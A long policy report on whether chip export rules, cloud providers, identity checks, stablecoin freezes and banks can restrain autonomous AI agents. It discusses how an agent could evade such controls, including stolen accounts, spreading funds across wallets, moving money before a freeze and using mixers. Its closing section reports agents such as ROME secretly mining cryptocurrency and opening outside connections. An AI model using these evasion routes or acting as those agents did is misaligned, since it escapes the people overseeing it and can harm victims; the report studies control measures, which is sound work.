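An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A customer running 40,000 of them for 90 days at 35% of top speed would do about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the provider could tell from its own records that this customer might have a run to report. The server with eight H200s, working at the same rate for a whole year, would do about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of that threshold.

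Workload classification relies on differences in how training and running a model use hardware. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends a lot of data between them. Serving customers takes fewer chips at a time, and the load varies with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers can tell the two apart at large scale, although customers might learn to disguise their work. An agent running its own copy of a model would look to the provider like a small business running a chatbot.

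The fourth check is the only one that could identify the agent, but it is also the one that strains client privacy. Hospitals, law firms and banks rent servers on the understanding that the provider will not look inside them. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help, though they say it needs more research. The chip itself protects the data and can certify facts about it, so a customer could prove that it was running an approved model without showing the provider anything else. This would suit honest customers best, since an agent trying to stay hidden would have no reason to offer the proof.

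Their findings on enforcement have the same gap. Providers can easily cut off an account, but they can't yet cut off a particular model wherever it appears on their machines, because they would first have to look for it in customers' code or data. The researchers suggest, for example, that a provider might shut down an AI that spreads like a computer worm, but somebody would have to tell the provider which account the worm was using.

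### From the 2021 order to the Remote Access Security Act

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and abandoning them before investigators could catch them. The order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also let the department bar or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries, a power much like the Treasury's over correspondent accounts under section 311.

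The Commerce Department published a draft rule for cloud providers in January 2024. Each provider would have had to work out which customers were foreign, collect their names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, verify them, and certify its compliance every year. It would have had to make its foreign resellers do the same. The draft had no exemption for small rentals or free trials. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models, a duty added by Biden's 2023 order.

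Much of the work would have fallen on small companies. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a filing to the department by i2Coalition, a trade group for cloud, web-hosting and data-centre firms, says that most of the group's members are small or medium-sized. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, removing the basis for the AI reporting duty, but left his own 2021 order in place.

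BIS tried a lighter approach in January 2025. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, it updated its guidance for companies to list as a warning sign a request for computing power to train one of the largest models for a company headquartered in certain countries. BIS has since formally rescinded the rule.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found they could rent the chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there served customers in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

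The Remote Access Security Act would change that by extending the export-control law to cover remote use over a network. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced it, said that controls on physical exports still let China access American technology through the cloud. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Senate had not passed it when BIS acted on its own in November.

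### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access to chips in mid-November, days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, and the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS's announcement (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government had been divided over whether to issue it. The main terms below come from the text of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and the law firms' summaries.

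| Term | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to restricted companies |
| Restricted companies | Those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
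| Five named countries | Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, whoever the data centre serves |
| Exceptions | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, and, for the five countries, companies with American headquarters or parents, if suppliers report monthly |
| Deadline | Data centres already serving restricted companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |

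A recommender system is a program that suggests products or videos. To qualify for the exception, it may only rank, filter or suggest things that already exist, so a chatbot does not count. The exception for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement, so a data centre that Microsoft runs in Johor would still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to its list of places that now need licences, although the rule does not name it alongside the other five. The paper probably includes it because the rule also restored older licence requirements for groups of countries, one of which contains the Emirates.

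Before November, the Johor data centre's owner could change customers after the chips arrived without asking Washington. BIS now treats a switch to restricted customers above the threshold as a new transfer of the chips, so the owner needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre won't answer questions about them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a data centre also has to count computing power used by a customer that trains or supplies models for a restricted company.

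BIS has little direct power over an operator in Johor, so it relies on the operator's need for more chips. A data centre that ignores the rule may face "future export restrictions", and its suppliers have good reason to stop shipping to it. This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next chips, but less so to one content with the chips it has, just as Bank of Kunlun risked little by losing accounts it barely used.

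Lawyers mainly question BIS's authority to issue the rule and its claims about earlier deals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and then issued the rule without one. BIS now says that some of this business was already illegal under its 2023 rules, for example when a restricted company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants companies that broke those rules to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. Nvidia seems to have had the same threshold in mind earlier in November, when it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms'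 remote access*.

The rule applies to chips that leave the United States, so it appears not to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company. The 2024 draft would have required that data centre only to identify the customer.

### How much can stay under the threshold

An H100 has about the same total processing performance as an H200, roughly 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

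or about 95 servers of eight. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar figure of about 750 from TechCrunch. With the faster B200, about 330 chips would reach the limit. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

A limit of 750 chips is low for a company that wants to train a leading model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which score about the same as H100s. That is roughly 57 days. With 750 chips, the same run would take about five months, not counting the experiments that came first. Companies training today's largest models use tens of thousands of chips, so the limit would hold them back much more.

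The threshold is very high for anyone who only wants to run a model. The figures below use the hardware needs described in the previous section.

| Model | H100s or H200s for one copy | Share of the threshold | Copies that fit under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 0.13% | 759 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 1.1% | 94 |
| Kimi K2 | 16 | 2.1% | 47 |

BIS calculates these totals by adding up the use of all of a data centre's restricted customers, including use across "linked" data centres, which share work and data as if they were one site. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Spreading chips over unconnected sites greatly hinders a customer training one large model, but it hardly affects a customer running 500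 copies of R1 across six sites, because the copies don't need to communicate with each other.

Even a much lower threshold would not make the rule fit an agent, because the rule depends on where a company and its parent have their headquarters, and an agent has none. If an agent rents a server through the account of the American company that deployed it, the data centre's records show an American customer. The same is true if it uses an account that it or somebody else has stolen from an American. BIS wrote the rule to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and the location of a company's headquarters is a sensible test for that purpose.

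### Hosted models

Many agents send requests to a model on its developer's own machines instead of running one on a rented server, and an agent may do this dozens of times to finish one task. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, but for some agents the developer has more control than the cloud company does. The developer can see every request and refuse the next one. It doesn't need to know which country the agent's program is running in, because the program can do very little without the model.

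The developer's advantage lasts only while the agent needs that particular model. An agent with money could switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one, though it may then do the task less well. The drop in performance depends on the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

Developers have also struggled to keep out people they don't want to serve. OpenAI began blocking requests from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Resellers kept buying access and passing it on. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its models more than 16 million requests and train their own models on the answers. That averages about 670 requests per account,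 which an ordinary business customer could send in a few days. Anthropic has an interest in tighter rules on Chinese competitors, but its figures suggest that a determined user can open accounts faster than even an alert company closes them.

A limit based on nationality would be harder to apply than one based on a company's location or owners. An email address, a phone number and a bank card show at most where somebody lives and pays bills, so they don't distinguish a French citizen in Texas from her American neighbours. Banks faced a similar task under FATCA, but a model developer with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect their passports, or check only its business customers and trust them to know the nationality of their staff.

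### Resellers, small providers and foreign clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group, but an agent can avoid them because it needs only one server, from any provider. Hundreds of smaller companies rent out AI chips, and online marketplaces let individuals rent out the graphics cards in their own computers. An agent that lost its cloud account would have many more alternatives than the counterfeit drug sellers had when they lost a bank.

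Resellers make it harder to find out who is using a machine. Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 50 servers to a wholesaler in Singapore. The wholesaler rents ten of them to a small company, which sells time by the hour to people who pay in cryptocurrency. If police tell the data centre that server 31 is attacking a hospital, the data centre can switch the server off at once but can't say who was using it. The small company may then unknowingly move the attacker to server 32. The data centre could cut off the wholesaler, but that would also cut off the wholesaler's other customers. Banks faced the same difficulty with nested accounts.

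Washington can put pressure on European and Southeast Asian cloud providers through their chip supply, because they mostly use Nvidia chips. Chinese clouds that run on Huawei chips need nothing from an American supplier, so only Beijing can compel them to obey.

More customers may now want a cloud provider that the US government can't command. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It did not deny that Khan had lost his account, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection. The press reports and Microsoft's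 reply can both be true if the court stayed a customer while Khan lost access. Who decided to disconnect him remains unclear.

In a second case, in July 2025, the European Union blacklisted Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, though Indian law did not require it to. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. By then, according to press reports, Nayara had moved its email to an Indian company.

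In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee under oath that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He said he could not. Later that year the press reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. In April 2025 Microsoft had promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and Amazon has since opened a separate European cloud with its own management in Germany.

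Customers have been slow to leave so far. Synergy estimates that European companies have only about 15% of their home cloud market, roughly the same share as in 2022. Moving a large organisation's data and software can take years and cost millions. Moving an agent can be as simple as copying its files to another server, so it could easily use a provider still too small for a government ministry. But a European cloud would still have to obey European law, so a strong European provider would not prevent the European Union and the United States from restraining an agent if they agreed to do so before it could move.

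### Should small rentals require identification?

Heim and colleagues want governments to focus on the few companies that use enormous amounts of computing power. They see exempting everyone else as a strength because it spares most customers and protects their privacy. But this also exempts every rental an agent would need. The 2024 draft would have covered those rentals, so whether its checks should apply to them matters more for agents than for chip exports.

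The best argument for identity checks is that they cost very little compared with renting AI chips. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour, so a $2 check equals five minutes' rent. For a $5-a-month website on which the provider earns $1, the same check costs two months' profit. A government could therefore require checks only for rentals of chips that can run a strong model, and leave ordinary web hosting alone. It would have to revise the list of chips as models that run on smaller hardware improve.

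Identification also helps after an attack. If someone uses a rented server to attack a hospital, the provider can give the police the customer's real name. Even if a hacker stole the account, the police can call its owner, who can close it and say when the trouble began. Without an identity check, the same agent could return to the same provider a few minutes later with a new email address.

An identity check is a weak barrier to anyone who can afford the server. Suppose a provider finds and closes a bad account every ten days, and a stolen or borrowed identity that passes the check costs $50. The agent, or the person behind it, would need about 37 identities a year, for roughly $1,800, which adds less than 1% to the $210,000 rent. If the provider found each account within an hour, the agent would need more than 8,000 identities a year, for about $440,000. The speed of detection therefore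 matters far more than the check. Providers would probably also have to share the names they had blocked, or the agent could reuse each identity at another company.

The harm to honest customers is harder to measure. Some would give up and others would lack the right documents. A provider that feared penalties might refuse whole countries, as banks did when they dropped small Caribbean correspondents. Journalists and dissidents who rent servers under false names to avoid their own governments would have to trust a hosting company with their passports. Hackers could also steal the passport records that providers collected. If only American providers had to check, some customers would move to foreign ones, and an AI agent could move too.

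A narrow duty to check customers still seems reasonable for rentals of advanced AI chips. It would mainly help trace people, and its cost would be small relative to the price of the chips. It would work better if the countries that host the most chips adopted it together and also required providers to stop a reported machine within hours. Extending it to every small server would burden millions of people, and the agent on the dentist's account would pass the check anyway.

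## Payment systems as a point of control over AI agents, 2022 to 2026

An AI agent that rents a server has to pay for it, so a government that cannot find the agent might still be able to block its payments. In September 2025 Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, argued in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that governments should consider this. The piece appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views.

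### Denton's argument

Denton argues that limits on chips can slow training, but a trained model still becomes more capable when someone connects it to tools such as a web browser. He thinks money may be one of the most important of these tools, because an agent with money could hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise on social media.

Denton argues that payments share the four properties that make computing power a useful control point. They are quantifiable because every payment is an amount, and concentrated because a few banks, card networks and messaging systems handle most of them. They are also detectable and excludable, because those firms can see payments and refuse them. Citing Farrell and Newman, he concludes that if agents come to rely on firms such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, withdrawing access could serve as a "kill switch". Enforcement would not have to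 be perfect, he writes, as long as it made unwanted behaviour difficult enough. He suggests five tools.

1. Require people to register any wallet that an agent controls.
2. Manage more strictly the software connections through which agents reach financial services.
3. Restrict what an agent's wallet may buy, or cap how much it may spend.
4. Flag an agent's unusual payments and refer them for review.
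5. Prepare powers in advance to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

People would keep the financial freedom they have now, and governments could relax the rules if agents turned out to be less dangerous than feared. Denton leaves open whether central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority should be in charge.

He also answers the objection that an agent could use cryptocurrency instead. He writes that most hiring and buying still goes through regulated firms, and that an agent with cryptocurrency depends on the companies that exchange it for ordinary money. He expects cryptocurrency networks to concentrate around a few exchanges and issuers, as other networks have, but concedes that they might stay decentralised enough to require new methods of control.

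All five tools require somebody to know which payments come from agents. How easy that is depends on how the agent pays.

### Paying by card

In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa both announced payment services that let a person give an AI agent limited use of a card, for example to buy running shoes for no more than $120.

1. She registers her card with the assistant. Mastercard issues a token, which is a substitute card number that only this assistant can use, and she sets the limit.
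2. The assistant finds a pair for $95 and sends the token to the shop.
3. The shop's acquiring bank, which collects its card payments, asks Mastercard to approve the purchase.
4. Mastercard checks that the token belongs to this assistant and that the purchase is within the limit. It replaces the token with the real card number and asks the woman's bank.
5. Her bank checks her balance, looks for signs of fraud and approves the payment.

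The woman, the company that runs the assistant, the shop, the acquiring bank, Mastercard and her own bank could each have stopped the purchase. Most of them know that an agent is paying, and the woman's bank knows who she is. Denton's tools would be fairly easy to apply on this route, and the networks already offer a version of the third tool.

The checks work only as well as the limits they enforce. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. The shop and the bank had no reason to refuse, because the card was genuine and the amount was small. Researchers who tested agents with wallets have also found that some exceeded their spending limits. A limit is therefore safer in the card network's software than in the agent's instructions, which the agent may misread or ignore.

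Cards suit ordinary retail purchases better than the purchases that agents make from other software. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments, point out that Mastercard's service still needs a separate approval for each payment, which suits frequent small payments poorly. An agent researching a market might look up 500 records at one cent each, or $5 in total. At a common American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment, charging each lookup to a card separately would cost the seller about $150 in fees.

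### Paying with stablecoins

For such purchases, developers have turned to stablecoins, which are digital tokens that a company issues on a blockchain and promises to redeem, usually for one dollar each. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists four major standards for agent payments that appeared within about a year: x402, AP2, ACP and MPP. They do different jobs. For example, AP2, which Google introduced, records what a user has authorised and works with cards as well as stablecoins.

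Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, designed x402 and named it after the web's error code for "Payment Required". Suppose an agent needs one record from a company that sells weather data. The agent has an unhosted wallet, meaning no company holds the secret key that controls the money in it.

1. The agent asks the company's website for the record.
2. The website replies with a price, such as one cent in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle, and the blockchain address to pay.
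3. The agent uses its key to sign an authorisation that names the amount and the recipient. It sends this with a second request.
4. The website passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, sends the payment to the blockchain and often covers the fee.
5. The program that runs USDC checks the signature and the balance, and that Circle has blocked neither address. It then subtracts one cent from the agent's balance and adds it to the seller's.
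6. The facilitator confirms the payment, and the website sends the record.

No bank takes part, and nobody in the chain has to know whether the buyer is a person or a program.

| Who could refuse? | Card payment | Stablecoin payment from an unhosted wallet |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | Yes | Yes |
| The seller's payment service | Yes, the acquiring bank | Yes, the facilitator, but the seller can choose another or run its own |
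| The network | Yes, Mastercard or Visa | The firms that add payments to the blockchain can leave one out, but another may include it |
| Whoever holds the buyer's money | Yes, the issuing bank | Nobody, since the agent holds its own key |
| Whoever issues the money | Not involved | Yes, Circle, by blocking the address |
| The company running the agent's model | Yes | Yes, unless the agent runs its own copy |

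The second column supports Denton's prediction that hubs will form. Coinbase also runs a large facilitator, sells wallets for agents and operates Base, a blockchain that carries many of these payments. Coinbase and Circle are American companies that the US government can easily command. But a seller that disliked their rules could accept x402 payments through another facilitator and on another blockchain without changing much else.

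Mistaken crypto payments are also harder to undo than card payments, where a bank can often return the money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody about $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000.

Developers can build checks into the payment itself. In *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, See and Tan (2026), writing in a personal capacity, describe a prototype they built at Singapore's central bank and technology regulator. A program on the blockchain checks each payment against sanctions and source-of-funds rules, then passes, rejects or holds it. In one test, a payment exceeded the limit for unexplained money, so the system paid part of it at once and locked up the rest until the buyer supplied evidence. This could work well for companies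 that want to obey the rules, but an agent trying to avoid them would send its tokens directly, unless the issuer built the checks into every transfer.

### What an issuer can freeze

Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, already have a more drastic control. Each can add an address to a blocked list in the token's program, which stops any tokens held there from being moved. The issuer can do this without the owner's key or cooperation, and without knowing the owner's name or country or whether the owner is human. In early 2026 Tether said it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over links to crime. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, requires issuers licensed under it to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens.

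On 18 June 2026 American regulators proposed rules on whom those issuers must identify. An issuer would have to verify the customers it deals with directly, such as a firm that buys new tokens from it or redeems old ones (National Law Review, 2026). It would not have to identify people who got their tokens from somebody else, including anyone paying from an unhosted wallet. The regulators said that checking every holder worldwide would be nearly impossible and could cripple the industry.

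That is a reasonable judgment about cost, but it leaves the issuer able to freeze any address without knowing who owns most of them. Someone else has to tell it which address to freeze. Because a blockchain publishes every transfer, investigators can often follow money from one known address to others.

Suppose police learn that an agent attacked a hospital, and they trace the rent for its server to an address holding $9,000 in USDC. Circle can freeze the $9,000. If the agent had spread $90,000 across ten addresses, it would keep the other $81,000 until someone traced those too. It can create a new address instantly for free, and moving the money costs a few cents at most. Speed matters here, as it did against sellers of counterfeit software, but those sellers needed days or weeks to replace a merchant account. AMLBot, a company that helps firms screen cryptocurrency payments, reported in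 2025 that Tether's freezes took two steps, the first of which anyone could see on the blockchain, and that owners had moved about $78 million between the two. A program that watched for the first step could usually move the money in time.

In 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, pointed out two gaps. When one unhosted wallet pays another, no regulated company checks either side. And some tokens have no freeze function, so an owner who fears a freeze can swap into one of them. An agent could do this within seconds on an exchange that runs as a program on the blockchain, usually for well under 1% of the amount. But many criminals keep using stablecoins, and most of them evidently value a steady dollar price more than they fear a freeze. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency for governments and companies, estimated that stablecoins made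 up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2025.

### Tornado Cash, a service with no operator

An AI agent, or anyone else, can make payments harder for investigators to trace by using Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many users' money. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws 10 ether to a new address with a mathematical proof, which shows that the money came from one of the deposits but doesn't reveal which one. If 500 people have deposited the same amount, an observer has 500 possible sources for each withdrawal.

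In August 2022 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, blacklisted Tornado Cash, which it said North Korean hackers had used. Circle complied by freezing the USDC in the blacklisted addresses, and the website most people used to reach the service went offline. But the developers had given up the power to change the main programs, so they could not have shut them down even if ordered to, and anyone who knew how could still use them.

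Ethereum's block producers, the firms and individuals who assemble the batches in which the network records payments, could have shut out Tornado Cash only by acting together. In late 2022 more than 70% of new blocks came through services that left out blacklisted addresses. But a new block appears every 12 seconds, so a payment excluded from three blocks in four waits four blocks on average, or about 48 seconds. A Tornado Cash user only had to wait for a producer that would include the payment, whereas if a New York bank refuses a dollar payment, the sender has to find another correspondent bank that will accept it.

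A group of Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service, and Coinbase paid for the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block the property of foreigners, and the court held that programs nobody can change are not property, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The ruling did not protect programs that someone still controls. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

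The government could still prosecute people, and in August 2023 it charged Roman Storm, one of the developers. According to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* (2026), a jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury deadlocked on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, each carrying up to 20 years. Storm has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the conviction. She heard arguments in April 2026 and had not ruled when she set a second trial on the other charges for 26 April 2027.

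Storm's lawyers also rely on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about an internet provider whose customers pirated copyrighted work. The court ruled unanimously that knowing about the piracy did not make the provider liable. The provider had to have intended the piracy, for example by encouraging it or designing its service for that purpose. If Failla applies similar reasoning to Storm, prosecutors will find it harder to punish people who build services that others misuse.

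Prison may deter other developers, but it doesn't stop a program that is already running. An agent could also write and launch such a program itself. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that launches a pyramid scheme on a blockchain after its owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. If the owner is anonymous, there may be nobody to arrest. They suggest that researchers develop kill switches for programs that agents launch. A kill switch would work only if the agent or the blockchain included one.

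### Banks shut agents out

Banks have so far imposed the most effective restrictions on agents that use ordinary banking services. In autumn 2026 Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse, and some customers gave agents their banking passwords. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how four large financial firms responded between 13 and 20 October.

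| Firm | What it did | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Barred outside agents from acting inside accounts | Reading balances through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked unauthorised agents that tried to move money | Plans connections that let agents read information |
| Citigroup | Barred outside agents from logging in or making transactions | Limited reading through approved services |
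| Wells Fargo | Put the risk on the customer from 24 November | Agents, though it can cut them off at any time |

Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, although it had not seen any misbehave on its systems, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The same report found no confirmed case of a customer losing money. Bank of America is working with AI companies so that a person approves any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

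An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. Banks can look for signs such as a login from a data centre's network address, and an industry source told Reuters that banks usually spot such transactions. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week. Schwab has tens of millions of accounts, so either very few clients have tried this or the firm is missing many attempts.

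In earlier cases, it took penalties to make an intermediary give up a profitable client, but banks had their own financial reason to refuse AI agents. An agent could keep moving a household's spare cash to wherever it earned the most. National Law Review cites typical interest of about 0.1% on current accounts and 3.3% to 5% elsewhere, so a family with $10,000 would gain between $320 and $490 a year at its bank's expense. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Banks therefore have a reason to exaggerate the security risks of agents, though those risks are real.

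Customers who want to use agents may therefore lose a useful service, and those who use them anyway take on more risk. Wells Fargo's terms treat anything an agent does as authorised by the customer, and JPMorgan's will from January 2027. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions but indicated that liability law may need clarifying. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is also rewriting a 2024 rule on sharing account data, which a court has stopped it from enforcing. The new version could decide whether an agent counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge it for access.

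### "Know your agent"

A bank can admit some agents and refuse others only if it can tell them apart. Regulators and payment firms have begun to call this "know your agent", after banks' existing know-your-customer checks. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examines how payment systems could accommodate agents. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that the note calls for agents to have verifiable identities tied to a legal entity, so that a person or company is accountable for each one.

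The note also proposes keeping AI out of the final steps of a payment, according to Channel Africa. An agent could work out what its user wants and choose a supplier, but conventional software with fixed rules would authorise and settle the payment. This would limit the losses from honest mistakes. If the rules allow $500 a day to listed suppliers, an agent that misunderstands its instructions can lose at most that much a day, and only to those suppliers.

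Singapore has gone further towards a working system. On 19 November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, head of the country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), advised people not to give agents their passwords and announced a common protocol for agents. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* lists the information the protocol would give a bank.

- Who the agent is and whom it represents
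- What authority and instructions it has
- Where it comes from and how reliable it is

The bank would then decide what the agent may do and give it its own secure channel. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will also test agents that manage companies' cash and make payments with digital money, with participating banks setting the controls, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* in The Business Times. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority opened a review in January 2026 of how AI could change retail finance, including agents that act for customers. Denton's register of agents' wallets would serve a similar purpose to Singapore's protocol.

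These schemes identify only agents whose owners want them identified. An agent whose owner wanted to hide it would offer no credentials and log in as a person. Poppy, Meta's planned protocol for signaling to companies that an agent is acting for a customer, has the same limit. The schemes can still help indirectly. If most lawful agents used the special channel, a bank could treat any software it caught on the ordinary login page as suspicious, and blocking it would inconvenience fewer honest customers.

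### Is the need for ordinary money enough?

Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software must get through account opening, identity checks and decisions about who is liable before it can become a counterparty in ordinary finance. On a blockchain, it needs only a wallet. Denton answers that the agent still depends on the points where cryptocurrency becomes ordinary money. The table shows where ordinary money enters, and what a check there would reveal, when an agent runs its own copy of a model on a rented chip at $3 an hour, or about $2,200 a month.

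| How the agent pays | Where ordinary money enters | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner pays by card | The owner's bank | A person renting a server |
| Its owner buys stablecoins for it | The exchange that sells them | The owner's name |
| It earns stablecoins and pays a host that accepts them | The exchange where the host cashes them in | A hosting company with many customers |
| It earns stablecoins and pays somebody to rent the server | That person's exchange or bank | A person with a small side income |

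Somebody converts money in every row, which supports Denton's view. A hosting company may accept stablecoins, but it needs ordinary money for most of its chips, electricity and taxes. The agent itself doesn't have to pass a check in any row. In the last two rows, the exchange sees an ordinary customer. It could notice that the money came from a suspicious address, but only if investigators had already identified the address and the agent hadn't used a mixer. Marino and Juels add that some exchanges barely check identities and that others operate from countries with little regulation.

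The pressure would work better on large sums. Renting a hundred of the servers described in the previous section would cost about $21 million a year. A host would want a contract and a named customer, and an exchange would ask questions about that much money. An agent could split the business among many hosts and helpers, but each helper would take a cut and might steal the money, as some of Iran's middlemen reportedly did.

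An agent that needs only $2,200 a month could probably keep running for a long time unless somebody identified it. Denton says that AI systems without financial access cannot act "at a meaningful scale". That is plausible for hiring staff or buying a data centre, but less convincing for continuing to run or attacking a hospital, which can both be cheap.

Two measures would make it easier to control agents through the intermediaries they still depend on. Stablecoin issuers could freeze an address in one step within minutes of a credible report and give innocent owners a quick appeal. Any duty to identify customers who rent advanced AI chips could apply however they pay, so that they could not avoid it by using stablecoins. Neither measure would help against an agent that doesn't need to pay because its owner covers the bill or it runs on machines or accounts it has stolen.

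## What happened when agents left their assigned systems, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents did things on cloud machines that nobody had asked for, and some used other people's machines. These incidents are a first test of whether chip supply, cloud providers or payment systems can restrain an agent. Chip sellers played no part in stopping any of the agents. Payment firms played a part only once, when a card charge alerted an agent's owner a day late. Cloud providers and model developers could stop agents quickly, but only after somebody had noticed them.

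### Four cases

| | ROME, 2025 | Cloud bill, May 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Symantec's decoy, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the model? | A lab linked to Alibaba | Unclear, though the owner ran the agent | OpenAI | The victims, without knowing it |
| Whose machines? | Alibaba Cloud's, assigned to the lab | Amazon's, rented by the owner | OpenAI's, then other companies' | Any that the agent could hijack |
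| Who paid? | The lab | The owner | OpenAI for the model, the victims for their own machines | The victims, by design |
| Who noticed? | The cloud's firewall | The owner, from a card charge | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Symantec, which had set a trap |
| Who could stop it? | The lab or Alibaba Cloud | The owner or Amazon | OpenAI | Each victim separately |

ROME is an agent that researchers trained to write code and carry out tasks with other software. According to their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the first warning was an Alibaba Cloud firewall alert about forbidden network traffic from the training servers. The team suspected an intruder or a badly configured system, but the alerts kept returning, and training records showed that they coincided with moments when the agent was running code. It had used some of the lab's chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside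 computer, although none of its tasks called for either. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes this as a side effect of training by reward and reports that the team then tightened its restrictions.

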